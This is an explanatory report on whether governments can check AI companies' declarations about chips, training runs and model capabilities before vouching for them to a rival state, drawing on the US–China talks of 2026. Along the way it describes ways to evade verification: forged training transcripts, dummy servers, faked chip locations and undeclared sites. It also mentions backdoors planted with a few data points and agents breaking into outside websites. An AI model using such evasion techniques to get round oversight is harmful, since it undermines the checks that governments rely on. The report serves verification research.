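# Can Governments Verify What AI Companies Declare Before Vouching for It Abroad?

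## What a government vouches for when it passes on a company's declaration

Private companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek in China build the most advanced AI systems. A government that wants to reassure another government about AI must therefore pass on facts that a company holds, such as how many chips it runs, how it trained its latest model, or what that model can do. A *declaration* is a statement of such a fact by a company to its government, or by one government to another. A government *vouches* for a company's declaration when it presents the declaration to another state and stands behind it. *Verification* means checking a declaration against evidence that the declaring party does not fully control. *Assurance* is the degree of confidence a government states, given the checks it made.

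Rival states have long exchanged declarations in arms control. Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, each side counted its own long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, sent the other the figures twice a year and admitted inspectors to check them against the weapons. No states now exchange verified declarations about AI development. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither has said publicly what information it will share through them.

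### From the company to the rival state

Suppose a company tests whether its new model can break into the control systems of a power grid. Its engineers conclude that the model cannot, and the company reports this to its government. The government tells a rival state, which has been weighing whether to put its own networks on alert and must now decide whether to act on the report.

The engineers may be wrong. Their tests may have been too easy, or a colleague may find a better way to prompt the model a month later. The company may also lie, or leave out an awkward result, because it fears a regulator, a competitor or its investors.

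The government may be unable to tell a sound report from a bad one. If it has no staff who can run the tests, no access to the model and no law that entitles it to either, it knows only what the company told it. It can still choose how much to vouch for. If it writes that "the company reports that its model cannot do this", it commits itself only to relaying the message faithfully, but if it writes that "the model cannot do this", it vouches for a test that none of its officials saw. Officials writing a hurried diplomatic message can blur the two, and the rival may hear the stronger claim where the government meant the weaker one.

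Governments also have their own reasons to mislead. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times described a familiar pattern in which Beijing claims to be behind the United States and so wins concessions in negotiations. An American administration that prides itself on its lead may be tempted to overstate it, or to keep quiet about a weakness that a rival could exploit. A declaration can also leave out the most important project even if everything in it is accurate, and such an omission is harder to catch than a false figure. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told the same paper that Americans wonder whether China's professed focus on everyday applications is a "fake out" for a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

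The rival sees only the government's message. If the claim later proves false, the rival cannot easily tell whether the company made a mistake or the government lied, and it has strong reason to assume the government lied. A government that vouches for more than it knows therefore takes responsibility for the company's errors and loses credibility in the next exchange.

### Three kinds of fact

What it takes to check a declaration depends on its subject, and here some basic vocabulary helps.

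A modern AI model consists largely of *weights*, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Engineers produce the weights in a *training run*, in which computers process vast amounts of data and adjust the numbers step by step to improve the outputs. The finished weights are a file that anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run. Some companies publish the file, which makes the model *open-weight*. Others keep it on their own servers and let customers send in requests. Running a finished model is called *inference*. It takes far less computing per request than training does, though millions of requests can require a lot in total.

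Training and inference both consume *compute*, the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. The size of a training run is a count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and a rough estimate is a simple product:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A company with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, could complete about 8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at full speed, or about 3 × 10²⁶ at 40 per cent of that speed. A government that knows how many chips a company has can therefore set a ceiling on the computation the company used for training. But it cannot tell from the chips alone how large the training run was, or whether the chips were training a model or answering customers.

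A company's *computing capacity* is the most tangible thing it can declare. Chips sit in buildings, draw electricity and pass through manufacturers and suppliers, so some of the evidence is outside the company's control.

A declaration about a training run describes a past event: how many operations the run used, on what data, and by what method. The run leaves behind logs and copies of the weights saved along the way, and the company usually holds all of them. An official who visited the data centre a month later would see the same racks whether the declaration was true or false.

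*Model capabilities* belong to the finished model, and the way to learn about them is to run it. Getting a model to write a working cyberattack proves that it can, but if a tester fails, a more skilful one might still succeed. This makes "our model cannot do this" a much harder declaration to support than "our model can".

None of these facts can substitute for another. According to the Los Angeles Times, a White House memo of April 2026 alleged that Chinese actors were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the resulting model can approach the stronger one's performance at a fraction of the cost. If a company has done this, a truthful declaration of a small training run would mislead a rival that took it as a sign of a weak model.

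### Private owners

A government that declares its missiles owns them, so it can order an officer to count them and punish the officer for miscounting. A company that owns an AI model has its own lawyers and reasons for secrecy, and much of what a rival state would want to know about it is a trade secret that foreign competitors would also like to have. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the American state broadcaster VOA that the durability of any US–China incident channel would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

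The machines may also be outside the government's own territory. Chinese firms have used advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, and on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop them. According to *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, an analysis by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. If Beijing declared its companies' computing capacity, it would have to decide whether to count chips they rent abroad, and it could not send inspectors to those sites without the host country's consent.

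Unlike a missile, a model's weights can be in several places at once, because copying them leaves the original where it was. A declaration of where a model is held can therefore be true when the company makes it and false an hour later, without anything visible having moved.

Governments have made declarations about private industry before. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers privately owned chemical plants by obliging each member state to pass laws that require firms to report their production and admit international inspectors. These laws give each state the power over its industry that it needs to speak for that industry abroad. Triolo made a similar point about AI, telling VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring the major companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

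Private ownership also has some advantage for the rival. When a government misstates the number of its missiles, everyone who knows the truth works for that government. A false declaration about a company's model also depends on the silence of private employees, and some of them do speak out. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, publicly accusing the AI companies of "gambling with our lives". How much this helps depends on the country, since an employee in China runs greater risks in speaking out than one in California.

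### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. Four participants told the Los Angeles Times that when delegations met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The two governments reached one accord, in Peru in November 2024, to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Because it concerned the conduct of their own armed forces, neither government had to vouch for a company.

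Alarm in Washington and Beijing over Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, revived the subject in the spring of 2026. In May, after President Trump's visit, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). By 21 September, the two sides had also raised the idea of a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). President Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose wording also appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).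 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
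| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" | no such agreement listed |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but researchers normally reserve the term for hypothetical systems that far surpass people in almost every field. Neither government's text defines its term, so an American notice about "SI" and a Chinese notice about "AI" might not cover the same systems. Both texts also refer to exchanging *views*, and a government can give its view of a risk without declaring any facts about a company's chips, training runs or models.

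The incident channel comes closer to a real exchange of declarations, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as a hospital having to close because an AI system accidentally set off a cyberattack, VOA reported. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

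An incident notice would have to establish that distinction, mostly on a company's word. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside websites, Christopher LaRoche imagined agents entering sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He wrote that it was unclear how either government "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway"; his words appear in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A government that told Beijing or Washington that an intrusion was an accident in a company's test would be vouching for that company's logs, perhaps within hours and before any official had read them.

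Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Sharing testing methods could help each government weigh the other's test results, but it would not show either government how any particular model performed. China's public summary did not mention testing before release, and a week after the speech public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in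 November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In their readout, Chinese officials promised an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and greater cooperation on AI, but the meeting brought no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. CNA's analysis, published before the White House had issued a readout, mentioned no separate session of the AI dialogue and no decision on the channel's staffing or threshold. Trump told the summit's leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that infighting in Washington had left Beijing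 unsure whom it could talk to.

The most concrete AI result of Shenzhen is an agreement that Bessent described to the television channel CNBC. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. For now, the public has only Bessent's account of a private conversation, and the agreement concerns systems that both governments control themselves.

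Military contacts between the two countries are moving faster and cover more familiar subjects. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and a second group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Officers at such meetings can answer for their own ships and aircraft. Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

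On 3 December US administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have signed the administration's AI accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December, and aim to have a committee of independent board members review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). CNA's report does not mention any duty to give the auditor's findings to the government, which would need them before it could vouch for a company's models abroad.

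## Checking how much computing power a company has

A government can compare a company's declared computing capacity with records from satellite operators, power utilities, chip sellers, customs offices and landlords, each of which holds part of the evidence. Most of these records measure something other than chips, such as heat, electricity or sales, so the government has to estimate capacity from them and accept some error each time.

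### Satellite and thermal images

A satellite cannot see the chips, but it can see the equipment that removes their heat. Large AI data centres have rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, and on a sharp enough image an analyst can count the fans. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the research group explains how it turns that count into an estimate of power. It first fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so that it could predict a unit's capacity from its type, its size and the number of its fans. It then calculates:

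IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

*IT power* is the electricity the computing equipment draws at full load. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system must also remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the capacity in a permit.

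Epoch AI thinks that 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 500 MW, that means a range of about 360 to 700 MW, with a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside it. Misidentifying the equipment can produce larger errors. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, their model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

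Satellite images work best for checking claims about construction. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new data centre in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared the announcement with an image taken 18 days earlier, which showed unfinished foundations. By August the steelwork was only nearing completion. The paper acknowledged that Khazna might mean something else by "steel structures", and a government would have the same problem with any loosely worded declaration.

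Thermal images can help show whether a site is running. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared imaging as especially promising for finding concealed data centres, because so much heat is hard to mask. It also lists ways to avoid detection, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water.

Anyone can buy satellite images for roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and the European Space Agency provides lower-resolution ones for free. The International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what states tell it about their nuclear activities. It is not publicly known whether any government does the same for AI. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analysts could only hope that the United States secretly maintains its own credible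 estimate.

### Power and grid records

A utility knows how much electricity it has agreed to supply to a site, and its meters record how much the site uses. In May 2025 the utility in Memphis, Tennessee, announced that it was supplying 150 MW to Colossus, a data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), and expected to supply another 150 MW that autumn. Estimates based on the site's cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, so the utility's figure was much more precise.

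Developers also need air-quality permits for their diesel backup generators. Many American local governments publish these permits, which list the number and size of the generators and often the owner and the planned buildings. Publication practices vary in other countries, and companies sometimes change their plans after filing them.

A utility's records can miss electricity that a company generates itself. Photographs from a commissioned flight showed that xAI had 35 gas turbines at its Colossus data center by April 2025, although its permits covered only 15. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. According to The Decoder, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company was running turbines in violation of federal law. Regulators therefore do use records of on-site generation, but to control pollution.

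Meter readings also need interpretation. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. An average reading of 600 MW could come from a site with a capacity of 750 to 1,000 MW.

### From megawatts to chips

A government that has a power estimate for a site can use it to check the company's declared chip count. Colossus has 200,000 chips and a published capacity of 300 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the successor to Colossus, Colossus 2, at about 946 MW of IT power. At 1.5 kW per chip, Colossus 2 would hold about 630,000 chips.

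The real number of chips at Colossus 2 is probably about 440,000. SpaceX's stock-market prospectus, quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, lists two clusters of 110,000 chips and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. These are newer Nvidia models, and each accounts for about 2.15 kW. Epoch AI measures computing power in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would match a site's performance, and each newer chip is worth about 2.5 of them. An official who assumed the site used the older generation would overstate its number of chips by 43 per cent and understate its computing power by 43 per cent.

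The official also needs to know whether the megawatts refer to IT power, which runs the computing equipment, or facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for others. If the official treated 946 MW as facility power, the 1.4 ratio would give an IT power of 676 MW, and every result based on it would be lower.

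| Chips assumed | If 946 MW is IT power | If 946 MW is facility power |
|---|---|---|
| Older, 1.5 kW each | 630,000 chips, or 0.63 million H100-equivalents | 450,000 chips, or 0.45 million H100-equivalents |
| Newer, 2.15 kW each | 440,000 chips, or 1.11 million H100-equivalents | 314,000 chips, or 0.79 million H100-equivalents |

The 1.5 kW figure is ambiguous in the same way, because 300 MW is also the power xAI requested from the utility for the entire first Colossus site.

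The 946 MW estimate appears to come from the company's own declaration. The prospectus gives the power of the three groups of chips as 210, 220 and over 400 MW, or about 830 MW in all. Multiplying this by 1.14, Epoch AI's standard allowance for other computing equipment, gives 946 MW. The outside evidence is the cooling equipment, which Epoch AI thinks could support about 850 MW of IT power, and the power supply, which it thinks could support about 900 MW. Both are within about 10 per cent of the company's figure. This is good evidence that the site can run the chips in the prospectus, though SpaceX could have installed the same cooling and turbines even if the halls were half empty.

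Colossus 2 could carry out about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second at full speed, so a 90-day training run there at 40 per cent of that speed could use at most about 7 × 10²⁷ operations.

When a company has not disclosed which chips it uses, the chip type can affect an estimate of its computing power more than the error in the power figure does. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, assuming it runs Huawei's own Ascend chips. The same power would support about 143,000 H100-equivalents with the mix of Google chips that Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* assumes, and about 200,000 with the Nvidia chips of Colossus 2. Epoch AI also revises its estimates. On 6 November 2026, it cut the site's power from 184 to 170 MW and its Ascend 910C chips from 118,000 to about 105,000, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

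Declarations from Beijing and Washington might use different units. Hanso (2025) reports that China aimed for a national capacity of 300 exaflops (300 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) in 2025. That target is measured in operations on 32-bit numbers, while Epoch AI counts operations on 8-bit numbers, which AI chips carry out much faster.

### Chip makers' and customs records

Sales records give the number of chips directly, so a government that uses them doesn't have to estimate it from power. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. They point out that few companies make advanced chips, and that better methods of distributed training will let many separate data centres work together as one.

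Chips become harder to trace after the first sale. Nvidia sells chips to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which sell the finished servers to data centres directly or through intermediaries. Fortune (2025) reported that when Singapore investigated a possible fraud involving servers that had gone to Malaysia, the minister K. Shanmugam said he did not know for certain whether Malaysia was their final destination. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials noticed that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, had imported more of them than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold.

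Governments use these records more than any other source, mainly to enforce export controls. Malaysia's trade minister said in Fortune (2025) that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. The US Commerce Department also keeps licensing records, but a licence only gives permission to sell. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped by then. An official who estimated China's computing power from these licences would have counted hundreds of thousands of chips that were not in China.

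Smuggling causes the opposite error. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Supermicro servers to China. Fortune (2026) reported that the indictment did not name Supermicro as a defendant. In a letter to the Commerce Department published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators argued that if Nvidia could not detect the alleged diversion of chips bound for South-East Asia, it could hardly police those it shipped to China. Customs data also contain little information about chips that a country makes for itself, as China does with Huawei's.

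### Cloud providers' accounts

Many AI companies rent their computing power. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use them too. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from larger companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI notes that the terms for individual sites are often secret. If SpaceXAI declared all of Colossus 2 and Anthropic declared the part it rents, a government that added the two figures would count the rented chips twice.

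A cloud provider's billing records could show how much computing power a company rents, because the provider has to track how many chips each customer used and for how long. They are weaker evidence of who the customer is, since a company can rent through a subsidiary or a reseller. ChinaTalk's analysts argued that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud providers have to identify their customers, as banks do. The export licences that the Commerce Department has required for some countries since November do not by themselves show who logs in once the chips are running.

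### Counting chips on site

An inspector inside the building could see which model of chip is in the racks, and whether the racks are full, connected and switched on. For Colossus 2, that would show whether there are 440,000 chips or 630,000. The inspector could open a random sample of the racks. Nvidia sells the newer chips in racks of 72, so 440,000 of them would fill about 6,100 racks. If one rack in 20 were a dummy, opening 60 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If one in 100 were a dummy, the inspector would have to open about 300 for the same chance.

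The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes platform attestation, an existing technology that lets a chip show outsiders that it is a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates. Such a test would help inspectors detect fakes. The Washington Times (2026) reported that prosecutors in the Supermicro case accused the defendants of staging dummy servers to mislead inspectors.

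American officials already visit foreign data centres to enforce export rules. In late 2024, inspectors from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security went to a site in Malaysia and reportedly found Nvidia servers that should have been running still sealed in their shipping crates, according to Tom's Hardware. Satellite images of the building could not have shown this. But the inspectors were checking a buyer's compliance with American rules, not confirming a company's declared capacity at another state's request.

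Inspections to reassure a rival country have so far existed only in fields other than AI. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah (Uppsala University, 2026). Scher and Thiergart propose something similar for AI. International inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start immediately if they had access to the sites, which depends on law as well as diplomacy.

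The choice of inspector would affect what the visits could reveal. In the 99 arms-control arrangements covered by Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, inspectors sent by one state to another tend to examine particular items in depth, while those from international bodies have access to wider areas. Inspectors from another state might therefore be better placed to count racks at a declared site, and an international body to look for undeclared sites.

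None of these proposals appears to have led to a trial inspection of an AI data centre. The engineering firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system, but the system would check computations by repeating them and would not count chips.

### Checking a chip's location remotely

Cameras and repeat visits are expensive, and fewer would be needed if chips could report their own location. One way to locate a chip is to time its reply to a message from a server at a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second cannot be more than 150 kilometres from the server. Servers in other places can narrow down its position. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so the verifier knows which chip answered. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the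 key could fake the chip's location, and they doubt that current chips are secure enough against a determined government.

Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. In early December, members of Congress were discussing whether to add parts of the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips, to the annual defence bill. Both measures are meant to catch smuggling. A system that another state could rely on would also have to cover chips that never left the United States and chips that Chinese companies make.

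### Sites that nobody declares

All these checks work much better for examining known sites than for finding out whether any are missing. Epoch AI searches news reports, permits and satellite images for new sites, but estimates that its database covers 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and the true share could be between 30 and 78 per cent. It concentrates on sites that will reach roughly 100 MW. Ten 95 MW sites would together match Colossus 2, and each could pass for an ordinary commercial data centre.

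Computing power abroad is hard to check even when the site is well known. According to Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. Inspectors in China would not have found those chips, and inspectors in Malaysia would have needed the data centre operator's accounts to learn who was using them.

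Technical proposals tend to leave aside data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for verifying AI computation between rival states, treats them as out of scope, though it describes them as a very important problem whose solutions are more political than technical.

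## Checking what a training run used and produced

A government that has counted a company's chips still does not know what the company trained on them. Suppose a company declares that it trained its newest model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, which ran at 35 per cent of their peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Multiplying the number of chips by their actual speed and the training time gives about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations. An official can look up the peak speed and check the number of chips against outside evidence, but only the company knows how many of its chips it used for this model, on which days, and how fast they ran.

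The speed can change the answer a great deal. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, ran the same small model on the same 48 Nvidia chips with two sets of software. The chips reached about 27 per cent of peak speed with ordinary optimised software, and about 5 per cent with software that Gensyn, the researchers' company, had written to make every result exactly repeatable. Yet during the full training run with the slower software, the chips drew about half their maximum power on average. If the 100,000 chips in the example had run at 5 per cent of peak, the total would be 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, a seventh of the declared figure. An electricity meter might show little sign of the difference.

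### Committing to a record

The records that would settle these questions belong to the company, so a government needs a way to use them without simply trusting them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a scheme that later designs have built on. The company keeps a *training transcript* containing the code and settings, the training data in the order the run used them, and copies of the weights saved at intervals (*checkpoints*). From each file it computes a *hash*, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file and that nobody can use to reconstruct the contents. The company gives the government only the hashes. This *commitment* fixes the record before anyone asks about it, because a substitute file would not match the hash.

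The company also has to commit to the starting weights. Otherwise it could report one long run as several short ones, each beginning where another ended. Shavit proposes requiring companies to generate the starting weights from a known random-number generator and a short seed, so an inspector can confirm they contain no earlier training.

The inspector then picks random *segments*, the stretches of training between neighbouring checkpoints. The company must not be able to predict the choice when it commits, so *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) draws the segments using a number that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.

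The company brings the files for the chosen segments to a secure facility. Staff there confirm that the files match the hashes, load the checkpoint at the start of each segment and repeat the training steps on the same data. If the company told the truth, the weights should end up very close to those in the next checkpoint. Shavit suggests using a cluster that both sides trust, disconnected from outside networks. The inspector would learn whether the check succeeded without seeing the company's data or weights. The same cluster could search the training data for forbidden material and run agreed tests on the finished model.

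A government could build such a facility for the companies on its own territory. It would then have some evidence about a training run beyond the company's own claims. A rival state, however, would still receive only a message that the check had succeeded. To verify the result itself, the rival would have to help run the facility and trust every chip in it.

### How many segments to check

Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so the inspector has to rely on a sample, as with the racks in a data centre. If a share *p* of the segments is false and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

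1 − (1 − p)^k

If a share p of the segments is false and an inspector checks k of them at random, the chance that none of those checked is false is (1 − p)^k. If 1 per cent are false and the inspector checks 300, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. For a given number of checks, this chance depends on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on the length of the run.

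| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |

Whether 300 checks are enough depends on the declaration. A rival is unlikely to care if a company misstates the size of a run by 1 per cent, but it may care a great deal about a tiny amount of undeclared data. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Their run had 80,957 steps. If one were false, an inspector who checked 300 would have less than a 0.4 per cent chance of picking it. Sampling therefore supports a declaration about how much computation a run used much better than a declaration that something was absent from the data.

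The formula also assumes that repeating a false segment always exposes it. This is a fair assumption if the company made the segment up, but a clever forgery might survive. Researchers have already found ways to construct false transcripts that pass early versions of the check, and Nguyen and colleagues note that some of these forgeries cost less than honest training. A company with something to hide can also work backwards from the true record, and it may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training. Shavit left open the problem of designing a protocol that provably resists such a company.

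### When honest results differ

Honestly repeating the same segment can produce slightly different weights. Chips round the result of each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant figures rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips split them differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that identical training runs on three types of Nvidia chip produced results that differed more the longer the runs continued.

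One answer is to accept any result within a set tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues measure the distance between the weights from the repeated segment and the committed weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. Their full system also compares statistics from the declared run with those from a reference run carried out by the inspector. In tests on 2,700 training runs of very small models, the system wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4 per cent of honest runs, depending on the type of model. A government that might accuse a company based on such a check would find one false alarm in every 23 honest runs hard to accept.

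The checks took between 1.5 and 2.3 times as much computation as training the model once, mostly because of the reference run. No government could afford that for a frontier model. Repeating segments of the training took less than 1.5 seconds per run and could expose invented runs that copied genuine statistics, which the statistical check could not. A government worried mainly about invented records could therefore skip the reference run.

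Firms that sell training as a service also need to prove their work. *OVIG* (2026) describes a scheme in which the customer specifies the whole task, the provider commits to its record, and a committee repeats a random sample of the work before the customer pays. A government has less evidence to work with, because the company it is inspecting also wrote the specification.

Gensyn's software takes the other approach and removes the variation by making every chip add numbers in the same order and round the same way. Donaghy and colleagues used it to train Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, over 28 days, and published the data, code and checkpoints. Anyone can repeat any step on a single ordinary machine and compare the result bit for bit. The run stopped several times, and the team could confirm that the steps it repeated after each restart gave the same hashes as before.

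Open-1B is the most complete working prototype of a checkable training run, but training it was about five times slower than with ordinary software on the same 48 chips. The team therefore used only a tenth as much data as the developers of a comparable open model, and Open-1B scored lower on standard tests. Multiplying chips, speed and time in the same way gives about 6 × 10²¹ operations for Open-1B, so the 100,000-chip run in the example would be more than 40,000 times larger. Gensyn's library is also proprietary, and a government would want to examine it before relying on it.

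A secure facility with the same chips and software as the company might avoid much of this slowdown, since it would not need identical results from different kinds of chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that inference is already exactly repeatable under such conditions, and that DeepSeek has published software that achieves this for one of its large models, supposedly with little loss of speed. Training is harder to repeat exactly. A facility that checked Chinese companies this way would also need Huawei chips, which American inspectors would have to trust.

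Shorter segments take less computation to check but require the company to store more data. If the company in the example saved 10,000 checkpoints, 300 segments would make up 3 per cent of the run, and 1,000 chips in the secure facility would need about nine months to repeat them. With 100,000 checkpoints, the same chips would need less than a month to repeat 300 segments. Shavit estimates that a single checkpoint may take up terabytes, so even at one terabyte each the company would have to keep 100 petabytes until the inspector drew the sample. Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by drawing part of the sample after each pass through the data and deleting the remaining checkpoints. But a company that knows the total number of checks can see when the inspector has used them up, and can then cheat safely.

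### Runs that the company leaves out

An inspector can sample only records the company has submitted. If the company trained a second model on chips it never declared, every segment in the sample could be genuine and the company would pass.

For chips that the government knows about, Scher and Thiergart propose *compute accounting*. The company lists what all its chips were doing at all times, inspectors check the list, and the company then shows that too few unexplained hours remain for a forbidden run. The unexplained share has to be small. Suppose a company has 300,000 chips like those in the example and accounts for 95 per cent of their time over a year. The remaining 5 per cent equals 15,000 chips running all year, which at 35 per cent of peak speed could carry out 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, more than half as many as the declared run.

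Several methods could help explain those hours or find chips missing from the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into six layers: security features inside the chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues want the layers to be largely independent, so a company that defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

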